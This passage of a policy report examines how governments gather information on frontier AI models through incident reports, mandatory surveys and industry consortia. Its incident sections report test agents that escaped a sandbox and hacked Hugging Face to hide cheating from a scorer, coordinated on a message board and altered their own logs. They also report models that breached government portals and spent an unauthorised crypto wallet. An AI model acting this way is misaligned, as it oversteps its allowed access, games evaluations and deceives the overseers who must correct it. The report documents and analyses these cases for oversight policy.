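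An earlier complaint, in February, questioned whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, which called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, so a firm that wrongly claimed to have followed its framework could break the law even if every test score it published was correct. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had set out its narrower reading in the safety report it published with the model.

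In both cases, outsiders could spot the apparent problem by comparing published documents. If OpenAI had published a false test score, it would have been much harder to spot, because outsiders could not see the logs behind it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also shows one reason it is hard to enforce rules that a firm writes for itself. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, and the firm can clarify what it meant in the same week it releases the model.

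### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to compare OpenAI's account of its own testing with accounts from a victim and from independent investigators. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied them with code packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

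Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent, but did not know whose. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

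In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the findings preliminary. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it the week before. It also wrote that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. The alert of 19 July came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI added that the models had gone to extreme lengths to obtain the test answers.

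METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, reached a different conclusion about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, after OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Their 91-page analysis, which Forlini summarised in August, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to keep the automated scorer from detecting it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some also altered the records of their own actions.

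The incident matters for system cards as well as for security. If the plan had worked and nobody had noticed, OpenAI would have had a high but invalid ExploitGym score. But the break-in itself was strong evidence of hacking ability, and OpenAI acknowledged that it showed such abilities "do apply in real-world settings".

The investigators depended on OpenAI for both their records and the scope of their work. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers the longer period, and in it the company admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the report omits the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how likely the behaviour is to recur.

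### Why California's law did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official told California legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that similar breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

As Arnold and Llerena explain, California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Three require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

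When the two lawyers wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood analysis, published 16 days after the hearing, showed that the agents had, which strengthens the case that this was deception. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk remains a serious obstacle, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a firm has to report an incident only if it has already established both deception and greater danger, even though officials want the report so that they can find out whether either was involved.

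The state can also subpoena documents that OpenAI left out of its public account. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that his office had opened a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena in late September. Officials could do this only because they already knew of the incident.

### The Medicare portal

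Australia's experience shows how long a government can go without knowing what an AI agent has done. Early on 19 June 2026, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

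OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and test runs that followed the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, but it knew for at least 29. Better monitoring would have shortened the time before OpenAI found the breach, but OpenAI chose how long to wait after that. The EU's Code of Practice gives a firm five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved.

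OpenAI said it waited to share its findings because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also acknowledged unauthorised access to other Australian government websites. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI named four agencies in all.

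The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI's public updates show why officials should treat a firm's reassurances as provisional. On 28 July, the company wrote that its review had so far found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack. Within about two weeks, its staff had recorded the Medicare breach. That breach was smaller, so the July statement may still have been correct, but a reader in Canberra could easily have taken it to mean there was nothing to worry about.

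### OpenAI's list of incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI began to publish reports of incidents under a voluntary scheme, which it described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The company started with six reports, and by mid-October it had described 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

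According to Forlini's account of the October additions, all four incidents happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one incident, which OpenAI rated "critical", a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent some of the money to complete its task. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission.

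Officials learn things from these reports that they would probably never have learned otherwise, including what the models were reasoning about as they broke the rules. But they can't work out from the list how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI decides what counts as a reportable incident, and nobody outside the company knows how many cases it missed or judged too minor to publish. A rise in the number of reports could mean that the models are behaving worse or that the monitoring has improved.

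### Why firms shade their reports, and why they might not

Firms want customers to think their models are powerful, and even an admission can serve as advertising. In its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", argued that such models should help defenders, and invited security teams to apply for access to them. The account may still be true, but officials should be careful about taking a firm's description of its model's power at face value, particularly if the firm is about to sell that model.

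Liability for false statements gives firms a reason to report accurately. ZwillGen explains that SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so the ban should deter fabrication more than optimism. It has little effect on a firm that tests half-heartedly and accurately reports a low score.

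Employees are often the only people who could reveal that a firm has left something out of its reports. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but late amendments narrowed the group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a worrying test result might not qualify. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

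The best argument for trusting firms is that they have volunteered damaging information. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record, so OpenAI had reason to expect that investigators would eventually trace it. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the day before OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, the company had described a separate incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Medicare report is stronger evidence still, because Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email, and OpenAI might well have escaped detection if it had kept quiet.

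Firms may not stay this candid if candour hurts them. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, firms that report face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI has now spent months answering questions from Australian ministers and California's Attorney General, partly about incidents it disclosed itself. It has also asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it once opposed. A stricter law would require its competitors to make similar admissions.

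## Surveys and questions that firms must answer

A firm that writes its own report can leave out a subject, and readers may never notice. When officials write the questions, the firm has to answer, refuse or lie, and the officials can see which questions it skipped. But officials can only ask about what they already suspect, and a firm can answer a badly worded question truthfully while telling them very little.

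### The American survey of 2024

Until 2023, governments usually learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to warn them (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). President Biden tried to change this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defence.

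The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning frontier AI models. In September it proposed to make this reporting a regular requirement, in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have applied to American companies, and to anyone located in the United States, who planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a computing cluster above a certain size. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds.

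Each of these companies would have emailed the bureau every quarter to list what it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would also have had 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

The questions had to cover the company's training plans, who held the finished model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to cover the results of "relevant AI red-team testing", in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The bureau could add questions on anything else that raised national security concerns.

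The rule could have given officials unusually early notice. A company that planned in April to start training in October would have had to report the plan by 15 April, before the model existed. But a company that made its plans on 20 April and started training in May would first have reported the model in its July notice, and its detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August.

The public record doesn't show how well the 2024 survey worked. The proposed rule refers to companies that "completed the survey", so some did, but it doesn't give the number that received it or the number that replied. The Defense Production Act also bars officials from publishing the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. There is no public account of any decision that relied on the answers. With so few companies involved, even a high response rate could have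 been misleading, because the one that didn't answer might have had the most capable model.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year after the survey went out, and Commerce never finalised the rule. His order on frontier models, signed in June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It adds that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

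### Europe's power to demand answers

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can now compel the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents the act requires and any other information needed to assess its compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request. The provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider is responsible for any errors.

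According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the power has been in force since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were not so simple. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

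Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials wanted to know how firms prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission didn't send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. It separately asked more than 30 firms about copyright.

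A second set of requests concerned models' escapes from testing environments that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked both companies about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their safety practices. The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

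The request for every instance improves on OpenAI's voluntary list of incidents because a company that left a known breach out of its answer to the Commission would risk a fine. The answer would still omit any breaches the company hadn't found.

The companies may also dispute the Commission's right to ask. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the act does not cover testing because it exempts research. If they are right, Article 91 would be weakest for unreleased models, about which officials have the fewest other sources of information.

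Fines would come too slowly to help an official who has to make a decision next week. According to Euractiv, a firm that ignores a request risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission has sent a second one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also gives the firm at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. It can also reopen a closed case if it finds that it relied on misleading information, so a firm that misleads officials runs a long-term risk.

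The AI Office also needs people who can judge firms' answers. In 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. For now, informal talks with firms are the office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

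### The voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire that no firm has to answer. The questionnaire, launched in February 2025, grew out of the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its seven sections cover subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and labels AI-generated content.

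The OECD published the first 20 sets of answers in April 2025. The respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, and some much smaller organisations. Meta and xAI were not among the respondents.

The firms all answered the same questions, but in their own words and about very different businesses. When asked about risk evaluation, a frontier developer may describe tests for help with biological weapons, while a company that builds customer service software on someone else's model may describe its checks for privacy and bias. Even if both answers are complete, an official couldn't use them to rank the two companies' models.

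The OECD's review, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), drew what it called preliminary insights from these 20 reports. It compared the practices that organisations described but did not audit whether the organisations followed them. Officials can therefore use the questionnaire to learn which practices are common enough to ask every firm about. They can learn much less from it about capability, because most of the questions concern an organisation as a whole rather than a particular model.

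### Surveys of businesses and experts

Governments also survey businesses outside the frontier firms to learn how widely they have adopted AI. The results of such surveys depend heavily on the wording and the sample. In early 2024, the US Census Bureau found that about 5% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. At about the same time, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 72% of the organisations in its global survey had adopted AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses, including small shops and restaurants, whereas McKinsey surveys managers who choose to respond, many of them at large companies.

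Neither figure measures what AI can do, and slow adoption is not a sign of weak capability. A hospital may avoid a very capable model for legal reasons, while thousands of offices use a weak one to tidy emails. Adoption surveys do help officials plan labour policy and estimate how many organisations would suffer if a popular model failed.

Researchers can survey experts and forecasters about AI capability and later check their predictions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks, and published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International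 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Forecasters | Question | Median prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's, 2021 | Best score on MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Steinhardt's, 2021 | Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
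| Steinhardt's, 2021 | Best score at recognising deliberately distorted images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.1% | 4.3 points too high |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Year of Olympiad gold | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years too late |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Year of Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years too late |

The largest errors were all underestimates of progress, but the image result shows that forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Four questions, three of them about mathematics or exams, are too few for officials to work out how to correct the next forecast.

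A later study by the same institute is closer to what governments worry about. Between late 2024 and early 2025, it asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030. When researchers ran the test on OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, they found that it already matched the team. The specialists knew their field, but they had no access to o3, which was unreleased when they answered.

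### How a truthful answer can mislead

Although the American proposal defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, it didn't define which tests were "relevant", and much can depend on that word.

Suppose an official used this wording to ask a firm about its newest model's ability to attack computer networks. The firm might reply that the model completed none of the 20 simulated attacks its red team gave it. This could be true even if the red team tested the version that customers get, with its safeguards on, and allowed one attempt at each attack. Engineers working on a security product might have turned the safeguards off, allowed a hundred attempts and watched the model complete seven of the attacks. The firm leaves out that result because it doesn't call the engineers' work red-teaming. It may also have a stronger model that only its staff use, and not mention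 it because it takes "newest model" to mean the newest one on sale.

A better question would be longer:

> List all tests since 1 January of your models' ability to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Cover every model you have trained or are training, released or not. Include tests by any team or contractor, for any purpose, and tests that you abandoned. For each test, give the date, the model version, the safeguards in place, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing time per attempt and all scores. Identify any model that you have not tested with its safeguards off. If a later test produces a higher score, report it within seven days.

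This wording would cover the engineers' result and the internal model. The firm could no longer decide which tests were relevant, and officials would see how hard it had tried before reporting a failure.

The last sentence deals with answers that go out of date. Under the American proposal, a firm could have described its model accurately in August and owed no update until October, even if its engineers had since doubled the model's score with better software. A seven-day rule shortens that delay, but only if the firm keeps testing.

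Longer questions also create more work for both firms and the government. Commerce estimated that its rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split between 15 firms, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. A frontier developer could handle several times as much. The government may have the harder problem, because a firm that runs thousands of tests could comply fully and still leave the important result in a list that nobody has time to read. Officials could ask for the ten highest scores first and keep the full list for spot checks.

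Redrafting the questions wouldn't help with a danger that officials haven't imagined. Before July 2026, few would have thought to ask whether a firm's test agents had set up a message board and used it to coordinate an attack on another company. A catch-all question helps a little. The American proposal had one, covering other "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", but it relied on the firm to recognise the concern. Officials could also ask every firm about a problem that one has disclosed, as the Commission could now do with OpenAI's published incidents, but at least one firm would still have to notice the problem and be willing to talk about it.

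## Consortia of firms and public agencies

A government that questions firms one at a time gets answers in each firm's own terms. If one firm counts a hundred tries at a task as a single test and another counts them as a hundred tests, officials can't compare their failure rates. In a consortium, firms and agencies can agree on terms beforehand, and if several firms accept the same test, officials can compare their models directly. Members can also combine what they know. A hacking group might split an attack into three parts and ask a different firm's model for each, and no firm would recognise the plan from its own records.

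Firms can do much of this without revealing anything about a particular model, and most of what consortia have published so far concerns methods.

### The NIST consortium

NIST began recruiting for its consortium in November 2023 with a notice in the Federal Register (2023). It wanted organisations that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, mainly for research on evaluating AI and making it safer. The roughly 200 initial members, which NIST (2024) listed the following February, included Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, along with Bank of America and a trade union institute. Membership later passed 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

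NIST dropped the word "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and added the promotion of American AI technology to its aims. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped. In October, NIST listed about 190 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, several independent evaluators, a tractor manufacturer and the New York Public Library. Membership had fallen from 280, perhaps partly because existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay.

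The work is divided among six groups. One is writing templates for documenting models and tests, which could make system cards easier to compare. Another will share approaches to measuring chemical and biological risks. Three others will draft testing standards, look for gaps in evaluation science, and build tools for assessing risks. The sixth will work with the US intelligence agencies' research arm to study weaknesses such as leaks of sensitive information.

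These groups could show an official how to test a model, but not how any particular model scored, because NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium. Outsiders will learn even less, because members may describe their role publicly only in a paragraph that NIST has approved and must send NIST any opinion article for clearance.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to misuse models, and worrying new capabilities.

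Governments are not parties to this agreement. If one member warns the others about a new capability, officials will hear of it only if a firm or the Forum decides to tell them, or if a rule such as California's SB 53 requires a report. The Forum belongs to the NIST consortium and could raise such a warning there, but membership doesn't require it to.

Officials can, of course, read what the Forum publishes. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives firms and governments a shared vocabulary for three ways of judging whether a model is dangerous:

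- In a relative capability assessment, the firm compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the firm already considered safe, the firm can conclude that the new one is safe too.
- In a bottleneck assessment, the firm tests for a skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures.
- In a threat simulation assessment, people attempt a harmless version of a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the firm compares how often they succeed.

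With these terms, an official who hears that a firm "assessed" a model for biological risk can ask which method it used. A relative assessment is only as sound as the earlier judgement about the older model, and a bottleneck assessment fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids both problems but takes more people and time.

The Forum leaves that choice to each developer. It presents the report as a field-wide view rather than any one firm's method, and accepts that any approach that rigorously links evidence to conclusions may be equally valid. This position is reasonable in a young science, but no member would have had to change its practices to accept it.

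### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in collaboration with willing AI firms and critical infrastructure operators (Federal Register). The White House launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle.

The clearinghouse has already begun to take in software flaws and rank them by urgency, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), which gives no figures. The law firm Wiley Rein describes the process in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Participants submit flaws that AI tools have found. Gold Eagle confirms that the flaws are real, removes duplicates, and discloses the rest through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, already used for this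 purpose. It also helps decide which flaws to fix first.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the government did not name the participating companies or explain how it would protect their data, although SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

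Gold Eagle's purpose is to fix software, but it could also produce valuable knowledge about AI models as a by-product. A software maker can reproduce a reported flaw to confirm that it is real. If the report also listed the model used, the number of attempts and the amount of human help, officials would have evidence of what frontier models can do outside a test. Neither the White House nor Wiley Rein mentions any such record. Without it, a surge in reports could mean that models have improved or that more people are using them to look for flaws.

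### DualChem: a test built by a supplier

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Scale sells data and testing to AI developers and governments. It built the benchmark with the US testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI), under a research agreement that the two announced in February 2025. Scale also belongs to the NIST consortium, but this agreement is separate.

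FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives Scale's account of how the company and the centre divided the work. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts assembled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale researcher Madhu Sehwag led the project alongside the centre's staff.

DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. A question about how to synthesise a protein, for example, is ambiguous because the same process might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested whether each model answered correctly and whether its willingness to answer matched experts' views of the risk.

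Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best got about 67% right. With 600 questions, chance would typically move a score near 50% by only about four percentage points either way, so the best models' lead is probably real. But the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how chemists and novices would do on the same questions.

The models also answered most questions that they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Sehwag found this the most surprising result, though it may be less alarming than it sounds, since most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have a good reason. She added that the models showed no sign of weighing risk against benefit. Researchers would expect more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models did not refuse more often in those cases. Officials can use these results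 as evidence about the models' safeguards and the accuracy score as evidence about their capability.

Sehwag also wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. To measure that directly, researchers would have to watch novices attempt the work with and without the model, as in the Forum's threat simulations. DualChem's questions are better suited to comparing models with one another, or to checking whether a model has a piece of knowledge that experts consider a bottleneck.

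The government might have struggled to write this test alone, and Scale had the staff to do it. But Scale also does business with the firms whose models it tested, and one of them, Meta, paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025. These ties don't show that Scale favoured anyone, but officials shouldn't treat DualChem as independent of industry just because a government agency helped to develop it.

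Scale also hopes to sell more of these tests, and a worrying result would help it argue for them. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build them "over and over again" for any subject the government cares about.

Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones, and he said Scale had kept DualChem's data from the models. That protection depends on Scale, which sells training data, keeping the questions out of the rest of its business. The centre could check by writing a few dozen new questions of similar difficulty and giving them to the same models. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on the new ones, it might have seen Scale's before. NIST is also building an alternative, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on data that NIST provides exclusively for the purpose (Kelley,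 *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026).

### Project Glasswing

Sometimes a firm creates its own group. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Under what it called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Gold reported for CNN in July that some other firms had also delayed the wide release of their most advanced models to give key partners time to make repairs.

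The partners got better evidence than a system card could give. A company doesn't need to trust the developer's test scores if it has watched the model find a serious flaw in code its own engineers have checked for years. But Anthropic decided who would see this evidence and when. It said it was also discussing the model with US officials, again on its own timetable. Any government outside those discussions had to rely on Anthropic's public statements or on whatever a partner was free to pass on.

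Anthropic had a good security reason to keep the group small, since every extra user was another chance for the model to leak before the repairs were finished. The firm that makes a model is also the first to know how urgent the repairs are. But a firm's choice of partners may reflect its commercial interests as well as the public's, and officials can't easily tell the two apart. Executive Order 14409 lets officials help choose such partners, but only if the firm agrees.

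### What members keep to themselves

Firms have more say over a consortium's agenda than over questions they are required to answer, because the consortium's work stops if they withdraw. Suppose four firms would agree to publish the number of attempts behind every test result and a fifth refuses. The group must either drop the proposal or lose a member. If the fifth firm has the strongest model, the group may prefer to drop the proposal and issue a weaker standard in the name of all its members.

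*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, under which officials may soon let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that the government and others must be involved.

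Even firms that want a consortium to succeed may prefer receiving information to giving it. Suppose a firm discovers a way around its safeguards that also works on four competitors' models. Telling them costs it $1 million in staff time and lost advantage, and saves each of them $500,000. The group gains $1 million, but the firm that shared the discovery bears the whole cost. It will share only if it expects the others to share their own findings in return. Members may notice who never contributes in a group of six, but probably not in a group of 190. Even in a small group, nobody can tell whether a silent firm is withholding a finding or has none.

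Antitrust law also makes firms cautious, because competitors who discuss when to release their products can look like a cartel. Wiley Rein explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firms some protection from antitrust and other liability when they share information about cyber threats. That would help firms discuss a software flaw, but probably not a biology test or an agreement to delay a model. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

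Firms also have reason to doubt that the government can keep what they share confidential. A body that collects reports of unrepaired flaws or dangerous test results is an attractive target. In June 2026, Nextgov reported that hackers had breached an information-sharing network at the Department of Homeland Security.

NIST's October list has no Chinese developer, so officials can't learn anything first-hand from the consortium about the makers of DeepSeek or GLM. Smaller American firms object to the White House's plans for sharing its framework for testing frontier models. The White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August, and planned to share the details only with selected companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping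 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* feared that officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

### The case for a trusted forum

Secrecy frustrates outsiders, but it may persuade firms to talk. A firm that expects a fine or bad publicity will tell its lawyers about a near miss before it tells anyone else. American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. In 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which removes names and has no power to penalise anyone. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent NASA more than two million reports. These have exposed many hazards, but they can't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. An AI forum that firms trusted would likewise reveal hazards but not how common they are.

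The US government is now trying both to earn firms' trust so that they report problems and to enforce reporting. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began planning a system for AI firms to give early warning of breaches and of ways around their models' safeguards. That same week, its leaders warned firms that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning may speed up reports of incidents that would come out anyway, but it gives a firm less reason to mention a problem that nobody else would find. CISA, which has long worked with infrastructure companies on voluntary reporting, was still missing from public discussion of the task force in November, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*.

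No one knows whether trust produces accurate information about AI. No published study appears to compare what a consortium told a government about a model with what later proved true. Such a study would be hard to do now, because NIST has published little about its consortium's work and the Forum's members exchange their warnings in private. Gold Eagle would be the easiest place to start, because software makers can confirm or reject each flaw reported to it. If it published the number of reports and the share that proved real, outsiders could judge how reliable the firms' reports are, though not how much the firms leave out.

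## Secondments, hires and other exchanges of people

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer to work for a government brings knowledge that the firm did not select or approve for sharing, unlike the information that members of a consortium choose to give each other. A confidentiality agreement still limits how much the researcher may pass on.

### What people know that documents leave out

Readers of a system card can see a model's scores but usually can't tell which ones surprised the firm's staff, while a researcher who worked at the firm at the time would know. If the model learned to exploit software flaws months before anyone at the firm expected it to, officials have a reason to doubt the firm's next forecast.

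Former employees also know how much effort a good test needs. Suppose a firm gives a public institute two weeks with a new model. Testers who have never built software for such a model might spend the first week getting it to run commands reliably, and then mistake their own errors for the model's limits. A colleague from a frontier developer could spot the problem on the first day, or warn beforehand that two weeks was too short.

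They can also make good guesses about what a firm will try next. Researchers often drop an idea because it needs too much computing power, and return to it when they have more. Published documents seldom mention these abandoned experiments.

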